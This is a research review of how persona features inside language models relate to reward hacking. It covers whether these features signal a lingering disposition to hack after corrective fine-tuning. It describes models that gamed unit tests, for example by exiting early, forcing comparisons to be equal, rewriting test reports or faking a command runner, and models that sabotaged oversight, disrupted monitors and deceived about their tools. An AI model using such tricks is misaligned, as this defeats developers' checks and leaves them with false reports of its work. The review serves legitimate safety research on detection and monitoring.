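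Wang and colleagues tested whether the latent was a general detector of bad requests, using 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless instructions. A grading model picked out the jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. The latent's peak activation distinguished these from harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind produces a higher activation than a randomly chosen prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison with other jailbreaks is more informative because both groups of prompts try to get something forbidden out of the model and differ mainly in whether they use a character to do it.

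Steering GPT-4o towards the latent made it answer like a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, its reply was a wish for unlimited control over everybody's lives. This is good evidence that the latent represents some kind of exaggerated villain, but a coding model that quietly edits a test file might have little in common with such a character.

Three of the other latents (#89, #31 and #55) are most active in chats where the user tells the assistant to be sarcastic. A sarcastic character recommends terrible ideas, so it fits the bad-advice data about as well as a malicious one does.

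Different kinds of bad data raised different latents. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise the sarcasm latents #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to raise the understatement latent. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Steering towards the toxic persona latent made models recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering towards #31 did. Reward hacking differs from all of these kinds of data, so it may not mainly raise the toxic persona latent.

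Wang and colleagues also investigated why training on bad advice raises this latent. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the persona alone therefore reduces the training error on bad advice, as the persona explanation predicts. But training may reduce the error mainly in other ways, since many other changes to the weights would also help, and Wang and colleagues call the mechanism unclear.

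The same test could be run on reward hacks before training any model on them. If steering towards a persona feature makes a model better at predicting hard-coded solutions but worse at predicting honest ones, training on hacks would probably raise the feature's activation. If steering makes no difference, a later rise would more likely be a side effect.

### How closely the toxic persona latent tracks misalignment

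Among the models that Wang and colleagues trained on synthetic advice and code, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent's average activation on just one of the 44 questions was enough to classify the models accurately. The researchers had selected the latent using many of the same models, which weakens this evidence. An independent test would need new models and new kinds of training data.

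Questions designed to bring out misalignment separated the models better than unrelated everyday instructions did. Low readings after corrective fine-tuning are therefore weaker evidence that the reward-hacking disposition is gone if they come from everyday instructions.

The most important result for a retrained model is that the toxic persona latent rises with less bad training data than it takes to produce measurable misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the proportion that was bad. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75% for insecure code. The latent had already risen substantially when only 5% were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

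This shows that a persona feature can be raised in a model that passes a behavioural test. Wang and colleagues see a raised feature as a possible early warning, since the score rose when they added more bad data. However, the raised latent in the model trained on 5% bad data only showed the direction in which the training data was pushing that model. It did not predict anything that happened to the model later, because the model never received more bad data.

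A model's behaviour can also change even if it scores 0% on the 44 questions. In a broader set of tests on the code mixtures, the rate of vulnerable code rose above normal before other kinds of bad behaviour did. At low proportions of bad data, the latent might have reflected this narrower change. That would still be useful for a retrained coding model, because a raised latent alongside good answers to general questions would be a reason to look for hacks in its code.

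The sarcasm latents were less helpful for detecting misalignment. They changed smoothly with the proportion of bad data, but not all of the latents linked to misalignment rose with it. A feature can have a strong effect when used for steering and still be a poor detector.

### Features that fall

Wang and colleagues first looked only at latents that rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents that fell most after bad-advice training. These latents have negative numbers, starting with #-1, which fell the most.

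Several of the ten latents that best restored aligned behaviour are active on advice or explanations, and two are active where an answer begins in question-and-answer text. Latent #-1 is most active on web pages that give practical, instructive explanations. In chats, it is most active on a marker that opens each assistant message, where it is also the most active latent in the SAE. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced clear, neutral, practical advice, while steering away produced more whimsical and abstract answers. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona latent.

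Restoring this latent by steering brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model that OpenAI tested. Fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent, so the score is unlikely to have fallen only because the model could no longer answer sensibly. Steering with any of the other restoring latents made incoherence worse.

Many of the latents that were best at restoring aligned behaviour did little to make the original GPT-4o misaligned when the researchers suppressed them. The toxic persona latent, however, could be steered both to cause misalignment and to restore alignment. OpenAI infers that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it. If so, restoring the helpful assistant persona can suppress misalignment, even though losing that persona isn't enough to cause it.

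Corrective fine-tuning could succeed on an ordinary test either by lowering the driving features or by strengthening the protective ones without changing the driving ones. In the second case, the model would behave well only while the assistant persona stayed active, and a prompt that weakened that persona might bring the old behaviour back. A developer who measured only the assistant persona latent would see a full recovery in both cases.

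The retention ratio works for features that fall as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant persona latent averages 0.50 in the original model, 0.10 in the hacking model and 0.45 in the retrained model. Then

$$R = \frac{0.45 - 0.50}{0.10 - 0.50} = 0.125,$$

so correction has reversed seven-eighths of the fall. If the toxic persona latent in the same model had $R = 0.8$, that would suggest that the protective feature had recovered and the driver had not.

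OpenAI used open-ended questions to test models trained on bad advice. An assistant with a clear and helpful tone could still hard-code the answer to a unit test, so restoring this latent might help much less with reward hacking than it did with bad advice.

### Open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Vetter and colleagues ran a similar analysis on four models with public weights from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions between 17% and 35% of the time.

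They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, whereas Wang and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as the baseline. Comparing with the copy should cancel out any change that comes only from training on many medical questions. A developer studying reward hacking could do the same by training a copy of the original model on honest solutions to the same coding problems.

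Most of the 200 features that rose most, and most of the 200 that fell most, had no obvious connection to alignment. They tracked things like single tokens or conversation structure. Among the rest, the same themes appeared in all four models. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role play rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. GPT-4o had shown much the same rises and falls.

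Vetter and colleagues then steered with about 30 selected features per model, and around a fifth of these could make an aligned model misaligned. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. Steering towards it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Three strong features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different kind of misalignment on the same prompt. For example, one made the model demand that everybody worship it.

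To test whether adding any large vector to a model's activations would make it misbehave, the researchers also steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 features per model, drawn at random from those that had shifted most. On average, a random feature produced a misalignment rate of at most 0.2% while the model remained coherent. The selected features averaged between 2% and 5%. The content of the feature therefore mattered, although most of the selected features still had little effect.

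Two further results make persona features harder to use after correction. How far a feature had risen was unrelated to how strongly steering with it affected behaviour. And the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it in already misaligned models. A feature that can make the original model hack may therefore contribute little to the hacking model's behaviour. To find out, the developer has to steer the hacking model itself.

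Three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment, and one of the Qwen features, match features that Arditi and Chen reported in 2025 after selecting them by a different method. Vetter and colleagues used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained for those models, so the two analyses are not fully independent. The agreement shows that different selection methods can lead to the same features within one SAE, but a different SAE might divide up the activations differently.

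### Persona vectors and drift during training

Persona vectors are a second way to measure which traits rise. Anthropic's researchers computed them for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then fine-tuned models on datasets designed to bring out these traits and on datasets containing ordinary mistakes. Training on wrong answers to maths problems was enough to increase all three traits.

Across the datasets, how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector was strongly correlated with how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. This is some support for using the vectors as a measure. But the correlation is across many models, some of which changed enormously, so it provides little evidence about whether a small remaining shift in one retrained model matters.

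The same vectors helped predict a dataset's effect before training. The researchers measured how much further along a persona vector the dataset's answers lay than the answers the model would have written itself. Training on datasets with a larger difference produced more of the trait. The method also worked on individual conversations from a large collection of real chats, where training on those with the highest scores for a trait brought out more of it than training on a random sample. A developer could score a set of reward hacks this way to see along which of the three vectors, if any, training would be likely to shift the model.

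A later study followed similar directions while training was under way. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found a direction $d_t$ for each trait $t$ in the original model. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded the average activation $\bar h^{(k)}$ at the last token of the prompt. The change in each trait is then

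$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big) \cdot d_t,$$

where $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any of its answer. The reading therefore can't be a reaction to bad text that the model has just produced, which is a possible problem when researchers average over whole responses.

Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor, a statistical model that predicts the misalignment rate from the seven changes, on four datasets and tested it on three others. The tests covered 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In 217 checkpoints, more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and the monitor missed about four of these checkpoints (1.8%). It raised a false alarm on about five of the other 251 (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning by the time the misalignment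 rate crossed 6%.

A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation across the training runs used for calibration. Movement along it corresponded mainly to becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, though, training on ordinary maths problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Two Llama models moved equally far along the axis, yet the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The monitor used all seven traits to tell such cases apart.

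These results suggest that even harmless fine-tuning can move a model along an axis that looks like misalignment. Corrective fine-tuning could therefore cause part of a rise in persona features in the retrained model. To estimate that part, the developer could give the original model the same corrective training and measure how far its features move.

Nghiem and colleagues also found that their monitor worked less well when they changed the training method. Most of their runs used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the distance along the main axis stopped growing within ten steps, so it no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that a monitor may need recalibrating when the training method, the length of training or the model's initial alignment changes. A model that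 has learned to hack and then been corrected differs from their usual starting point in all three respects.

### Does the SAE still fit the model?

Wang and colleagues fitted their SAE before fine-tuning and used it to describe the fine-tuned models. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tested what happens to such readings in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Chopra fine-tuned it separately on four tasks, including maths problems and refusing harmful requests, and used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare its activations before and after.

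After 2,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations in a late layer had a similarity of 0.960 to the originals. The SAE latents computed from those activations had a similarity of only 0.557. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

Chopra interprets the fall as a real change in the concepts the model represents. Some of the fall may instead come from the SAEs in this experiment, which set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.00 and the input falls from 1.02 to 0.98, the activation has barely changed, but the latent falls from 1.02 to 0. Many such small changes could make the latents look very different even if the model represented much the same things as before.

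This result comes from one small model, and none of the tasks taught it to misbehave. But it means that a change in a single latent after corrective fine-tuning could reflect a poorer fit between the SAE and the retrained model. The developer can check how well the SAE reconstructs activations in all three versions of the model. Projecting the activations onto a persona vector provides a second check, because the projection has no threshold and changes smoothly with the activations.

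Steering the fine-tuned GPT-4o models away from the toxic persona latent also reduced misalignment, so the direction still had the expected effect after fine-tuning. This provides some reassurance for GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and left the model's representations largely intact. For longer training, they suggest tools such as crosscoders, which learn a single set of features from the activations of several models. Studying a model that learns to hack over a long run of reinforcement learning may require such tools.

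### Differences between prompts

Activations depend on the whole prompt, including the chat template, which is the fixed text and markers that a system places around messages. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined studies that compare a base model given plain text with its chat version given the same text inside a template. In three model families, this mismatch made the difference in activations between the two models appear to spread over 2.0 to 3.9 times as many dimensions as when both received the template.

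The original, hacking and retrained models would normally share a template, so this exact mistake is easy to avoid. A similar mistake could still occur if the developer recorded the hacking model's activations in its coding environment, with files and tool instructions in the prompt, but recorded the original model's activations in a plain chat. The assistant persona latent would be especially prone to this error because it activates most strongly on one of the template's markers.

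Matching the templates was not enough to find the direction tied to safety, because much of the remaining change was common to harmful and harmless prompts. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average change on harmless prompts. This made the main direction of change much more similar to a known "refusal direction", raising the cosine similarity from between 0.18 and 0.39 to between 0.50 and 0.86. For a persona feature, the same correction would be

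$$\Delta_{\text{specific}} = \Delta_{\text{test prompts}} - \Delta_{\text{control prompts}}.$$

If a feature has risen by 0.10 on hackable coding tasks and by 0.08 on questions about cooking, only 0.02 of the rise is specific to the coding tasks.

This subtraction suits a search for dormant features, which rise only on trigger prompts, but it could hide an active one. If a hacking model's bad character had spread to every conversation, the feature would also be raised when the model discussed cooking, and the subtraction would remove most of the evidence. It is safer to look at both changes before subtracting one from the other.

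### Kinds of misalignment the features could miss

Researchers chose these features because they were linked to known misalignment, and Wang and colleagues found a case that the toxic persona latent did not detect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, including vulnerable code and wrong maths solutions. The latent was not very active in the resulting models, but some of them gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned. One such answer advised a user who wanted to keep a neighbour off the lawn to urinate on it every morning to assert dominance.

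Wang and colleagues doubt that this was emergent misalignment, because good and bad human data had similar effects, and in ordinary GPT-4o the misaligned answers came mostly from models that had also become incoherent. Whatever the cause, a developer relying on the latent alone would have had little warning.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the features without their test for misalignment. They ranked the latents by how much their activation rose on examples from the fine-tuning datasets instead of on the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the final ten latents ranked outside the top 1,000. Someone who read through the top hundred latents might therefore have spotted the toxic persona without knowing how the models would behave. To confirm that it mattered, they would still have needed a known behaviour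 to measure while steering.

For reward hacking, the developer can test a feature by steering the hacking model away from it and counting whether the model hacks less. This test no longer works once corrective fine-tuning has stopped the hacks, so the developer has reason to keep a copy of the hacking model and choose the features from it.

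## Persona features in models trained to reward hack

If a persona feature never rose while a model learned to reward hack, a low reading after corrective fine-tuning cannot show that the hacking disposition is gone. The features in the previous section rose after training on bad advice or insecure code. Wang and colleagues also measured one of them, the toxic persona latent, in a version of GPT-4o they had trained to reward hack.

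### The toxic persona latent in a hacking GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues compared two reward-hacking models, each with a control that had similar training but did not hack. They made the first by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that modified unit tests, skipped them or hard-coded the expected results. They fine-tuned its control on answers with no attempted hacks. They trained the second, a model from the o3-mini family, through reinforcement learning with a grader that did not detect changes to the unit tests. By the end of training, this model hacked about 80% of the time. Its control, trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, attempted to hack close to 0% of the time.

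Both hacking models scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. The researchers suspected subtler side effects, so they ran three more tests. For tool deception, they asked questions that the model could answer only with a tool it didn't have, and counted how often it confidently answered anyway. For oversight sabotage, they gave the model a goal, such as making its own software more efficient, that it could pursue by removing safety checks. For the third test, they asked about events after its training data ended, to see whether it made up facts.

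The hacking GPT-4o did substantially worse than its twin on all three tests. The hacking o3-mini did worse than its twin on tool deception and oversight sabotage but not on made-up facts. During reinforcement learning, deception and sabotage increased in the hacking o3-mini and decreased in its twin. The twin had the same practice on coding tasks, so that practice can't explain the increase.

On the questions from the main misalignment test, the toxic persona latent was more active in the hacking GPT-4o than in its twin, but less active than in models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. Few of these questions are about programming, so the higher activity is unlikely to be a reaction to hacked code in the conversation.

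This is direct evidence that training a model to hack can increase a persona feature's activation. But it covers only one way of learning to hack, because this GPT-4o model learned by imitating written examples. Wang and colleagues do not report the latent's activation in o3-mini, which learned to hack by trial and error.

Because the latent rose less in this model, its retention ratio would also be less precise than in the broadly misaligned models.

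### Latents for deception and crime

Wang and colleagues also looked for latents connected with the side effects of hacking. They steered with the 100 latents that stood out most on the prompts of the three extra tests after hack training. A "deception" latent, which is highly active on conversations where one character lies to another, was the second most effective at increasing tool deception. A "description of crimes" latent was the most effective at increasing oversight sabotage.

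Steering the original GPT-4o towards either of these latents raised its scores on all three tests. Steering towards the toxic persona latent increased oversight sabotage and made-up facts but not tool deception. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona latent could therefore miss the feature most relevant to a model that falsely claims to have done its work.

It is doubtful whether the two new latents count as persona features. Many kinds of character lie, and a judge or a journalist can describe a crime as easily as a criminal can. The latents may represent the subject of a text more than the type of person speaking.

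These steering tests measured deception, sabotage and made-up facts in a model that had not learned to hack. They did not count hacked unit tests, so they cannot show whether hacking depends on any of the three latents.

A related experiment shows why the twin matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Training on hacking data and training on harmless human-written data both raised this rate, to as much as three times the original. Most of the new misaligned answers were of the same types as before. Without a comparison model, a researcher could easily have attributed the increase to hacking, even though ordinary fine-tuning can also cause it.

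### Does hacking change a model's character?

Persona features should rise most if learning to hack changes the model's character in general. Experiments on behaviour disagree about how often this happens.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on short conversations in which the assistant games the way its answer will be graded. Many of the tasks have nothing to do with computers. One example, given by Khursheed, Morris and Roger in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), is writing a thank-you note that is scored by counting phrases like "grateful". According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the trained models also hacked on new tasks, including more realistic ones. Only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

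The same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stronger effect from reinforcement learning. Their models learned to reward hack in Anthropic's coding environments and then showed broad misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Outsiders could not repeat this experiment exactly, because the environments and Claude's weights are private.

In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom attempted an open replication at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, a model with a fully public training process, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained the models on difficult programming problems with three loopholes. A solution could exit with a success code before the tests ran, make every comparison come out as equal, or change the test report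 to show "passed".

The researchers told the models about the loopholes in one of two ways, as MacDiarmid and colleagues had done. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks, and the later instructions didn't mention the hacks. The comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

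Every model learned to hack in most of the prompted runs. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on four tests for some of the models that learned to hack. The first test uses questions from Betley and colleagues.

| Hacking model | Betley questions | Questions on alignment | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
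|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the misalignment is in the last two columns, and which of the two is worse varies by model. Even two runs of the same model gave 65% and 39% on the same test. If a single villainous character had taken over the model, the results would probably have been more consistent. Rates on the Betley questions are low for every model. Wang and colleagues used similar questions to select the toxic persona latent, so a developer who used them to look for persona features in these models might find little.

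Hacking may not have caused all of this misalignment. The synthetic documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. The Olmo 7B comparison model, which had no loopholes to exploit, also became slightly more misaligned. In another setting, which combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. However, fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its average misalignment score by only about 4 points, so open models of this size may be less prone to broad misalignment than GPT-4o.

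Golechha and colleagues noticed that some models hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened more often when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was stronger, and models trained without the penalty were more misaligned. They suggest that a model that reasons openly about a hack may generalise more from it, but they compared only a few runs and draw no firm conclusion.

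The report also offers several untested reasons why hacking did not change the models more consistently. With only three loopholes, a model can memorise the hacks without learning to seek reward in general. Open models may associate hacking less strongly with immorality than Claude does. They may also have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant, and so be less likely to infer "I am a bad model" from "I am doing bad things". A commenter on the report proposes testing the last idea by finding the direction that represents the model's self and strengthening or removing it during the misalignment tests.

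### Hacking as a set of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less change in character. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on a wide variety of hackable coding tasks, without telling the models about the hacks beforehand. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" first. It also learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success, a trick that worked on many tasks.

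Both trained models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor disruption test, as it had before training. Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on bad examples, so it is hard to explain the low scores by saying that the models have no bad character to bring out.

Yudelson and Ivanov think that the models learned a "toolkit" of hacks and a mild preference for using them. The models hacked often on tasks that resembled their training and did poorly on others. If they had learned to seek reward wherever they could, they should have hacked about evenly across new tasks. In one maze task, the model seldom looked for the file that computed its reward, but it exploited the file when it found it.

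The researchers also tried to produce a bad character on purpose. Partway through training, they added an instruction never to hack, in some versions describing hacking as a clear sign of a misaligned model. They expected that disobeying the instruction might teach the model to see itself as bad. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but the models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning and did not become broadly misaligned.

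The synthetic documents may explain the difference from earlier work. They may teach a model to represent reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Models that find their hacks one at a time would be less likely to learn a connection between them. However, Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow, since almost all their tasks involved software engineering.

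These results don't directly show whether persona features became more active. The toxic persona latent can become more active while a model's misalignment score is still 0%, so it might have done so in Kimi or GPT-OSS too. But if hacking is a set of tricks, there is less reason to expect this, and the hacking GPT-4o is weak evidence about models trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may strengthen only the trick that earned the reward, unlike training on written examples.

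### Hacking in a model with a trained character

Khursheed and colleagues asked whether deliberately training a character into a model would protect it from learning to reward hack. They taught GPT-OSS 20B a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to track because the original model had neither preference. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning with another model as judge.

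The researchers then trained models with and without this character on hackable coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov's project. They measured hacking on programming problems whose tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating or treating the faulty tests as special cases. Without character training, the hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a trained character also learned to hack, and they hacked no less when constitution questions made up about a quarter of the training.

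Parts of the character survived. The character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the other model on the School of Reward Hacks tasks, which are short written exercises. They mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses, but their preference for America often weakened. Extreme broad misalignment stayed close to zero.

A model can therefore break a central rule of its character in one setting and keep much of that character in others. Khursheed and colleagues measured only behaviour, so what happened to the models' persona features is unknown. If the features changed with behaviour, readings taken in ordinary conversation would stay close to the original model's even though the model hacked its coding tasks, and the developer would also need to take readings during coding.

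Their other experiment, which did not involve reward hacking, suggests another reason a persona feature's activation might stay low. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The character-trained model prefaced 92% of its harmful answers with an argument that its rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so for 34% of its harmful answers. If a model justifies its hacks in the same way, it might hack without representing itself as a rule-breaker.

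### Signals that follow the hack

Other researchers have found internal signals that follow reward hacking closely but do not represent a type of character. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on coding problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. For about ten training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. They then went back to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they returned to hacking, this time replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail.

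This pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model. Hacking can therefore almost disappear for a while without corrective fine-tuning and then return. When Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking. Honest behaviour may thus depend on how often honest solutions earn reward. A developer can test this by giving the retrained model problems that it cannot solve.

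Wu and Tang then looked for directions for shortcut-taking, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each concept, none of them about code, and used the mean difference in activations as the direction. The shortcut direction rose with the hack rate during training and stayed flat in models that could not rewrite the tests. A randomly chosen hacking attempt scored higher on it than a randomly chosen honest attempt about 97% of the time. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. The directions for deception and awareness of evaluation followed hacking less consistently.

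In these models, hacking looked more like taking an easy way out than trying to deceive someone. The three directions barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the versions from the original and hacking models. This gives some support for using a direction from the original model to measure a later one, although both models are small and learned only one kind of hack.

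Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found a direction for the decision to hack. They used 103 long transcripts in which Qwen3.5-27B, which they had not trained to hack, attempted coding tasks with faulty tests. In 42 of these, the model hacked successfully. Another model labelled the passages where Qwen was hacking and those where it explicitly declined to.

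For each kind of passage, the researchers computed how its activations differed from the rest of the same transcript. This gave a hacking vector $v_h$ and a declining vector $v_d$. After scaling both to length 1, they took the difference and scaled it again:

$$u = \frac{\hat v_h - \hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h - \hat v_d \rVert}$$

The subtraction matters because the two original vectors were partly alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Both kinds of passage tend to come when the model has finished thinking and is about to act, so comparing hacks with ordinary reasoning would pick up this readiness to act as well as the hack.

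One end of the direction $u$ corresponds to words such as "trick" and "disguise", and the other to words such as "confirm" and "correct". Steering against $u$ reduced hacking, including on tasks outside coding. Meek and colleagues noticed that readings were especially unstable shortly before a hack. They suggest that short spikes may predict hacking better than an average does.

### An SAE monitor for hacking

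In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3) on School of Reward Hacks examples, and a control version of each on ordinary instructions. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from both versions, then trained a classifier to tell from the SAE latents which version had produced a token. They did not look for persona features among the latents.

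The classifier gives each token $t$ in each monitored layer $\ell$ a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that it came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these over the set of tokens $T$ and the set of layers $L$:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

If the result is at least 0.5, the monitor labels the whole answer a hack. The researchers tested the monitor on model versions left out of its training. These versions had been trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The monitor's probability generally rose with the share of hacking examples.

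Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's labels with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1. For models trained on 5% hacking examples, F1 was 0.76 in Llama, 0.90 in Qwen and 0.91 in Falcon. For models trained only on hacking examples, it was 0.96 in Llama, 0.78 in Qwen and 0.90 in Falcon.

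The main uncertainty is what the classifier learned. Its training labels marked every token from the hacking version as hacking, even where the model was behaving normally. The two versions were also trained on very different data, so the classifier could partly have learned differences in subject or style. A high reading shows only that a model resembles one trained on hacking examples, not that it is hacking or intends to. A better control would be a version trained on honest answers to the same School of Reward Hacks tasks.

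When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was highest near the beginning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A developer who measured the signal only in the last few tokens would therefore get a misleading comparison between the two.

### A state that builds up before a hack

Activation along the task badness direction that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found in Qwen3.6-27B rises before the model hacks. They split the direction into a mood part, made up of emotion directions, and a remainder that mostly concerns the state of the task. The mood part was closest to feelings such as being desperate, overwhelmed and ashamed. On a problem where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, steering against the mood part alone reduced cheating to 33%, while steering against the remainder reduced it to 70%.

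Unlike a persona, a mood like this can change within a single task while the character stays the same. In the Qwen runs that cheated, task badness peaked at 6.5% of the size of the activations and fell to 0.8% by the last three turns. In runs that kept failing honestly, it was still 5.6% at the end, so measuring only the end of each run would have made the honest runs look worse.

Steering against task badness also reduced hacking in two other models, from 18.7% to 4.0% in GPT-OSS 20B and from 42% to 20% in Gemma 4 31B. But it had no effect on a second Gemma task, where the instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the direction affects hacks that the model recognises as forbidden. They also note that the steering doses that worked were about ten times the natural rise in task badness before a hack, so task badness probably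 explains only part of why models hack.

Honest models also reach high task badness when they fail, so high task badness alone is not evidence of a hacking disposition. It is more useful for choosing test conditions. A retrained model that has been given only solvable problems may not have returned to the state in which it used to hack. The developer could give it impossible problems, check that task badness rises as much as it did in the hacking model, and then see whether it cheats.

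### How sensitive and specific are persona features?

A persona feature is sensitive to hacking if it usually rises when a model learns to hack, and specific if it seldom rises for other reasons. The signals in this table represent different things, and only the first is clearly a persona feature. They also differ in what happens to them when no hack takes place.

| Signal | What it represents | Reading without a hack |
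|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona latent | A villainous character | Raised on general questions in the hacking GPT-4o |
| Shortcut direction | Taking an illegitimate easy route | Flat in models that could not rewrite the tests |
| Direction for the decision to hack | Choosing to hack instead of declining | Low when the model declined |
| SAE monitor | Similarity to a model trained on hacking examples | Low in models trained on ordinary instructions |
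| Task badness | A task going badly | High in honest failures |

The shortcut and decision directions are good at identifying hacks as they happen. They are less useful for a retrained model that no longer hacks in ordinary tests, because they would probably read low whether or not the disposition remained. The toxic persona latent rose even on questions that gave the model nothing to hack, so a persona feature could, in principle, reveal a disposition even when the model isn't hacking.

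The sensitivity of persona features to reward hacking is almost unknown. The direct evidence is that one persona feature rose in GPT-4o after training on one set of written hacks. Even if the feature rose in only 5% of hacking models, a single trial like this would succeed one time in twenty. Hacking had so little effect on the rest of Kimi's and GPT-OSS's behaviour that there is reason to expect lower sensitivity in models that learn to hack through reinforcement learning than in GPT-4o.

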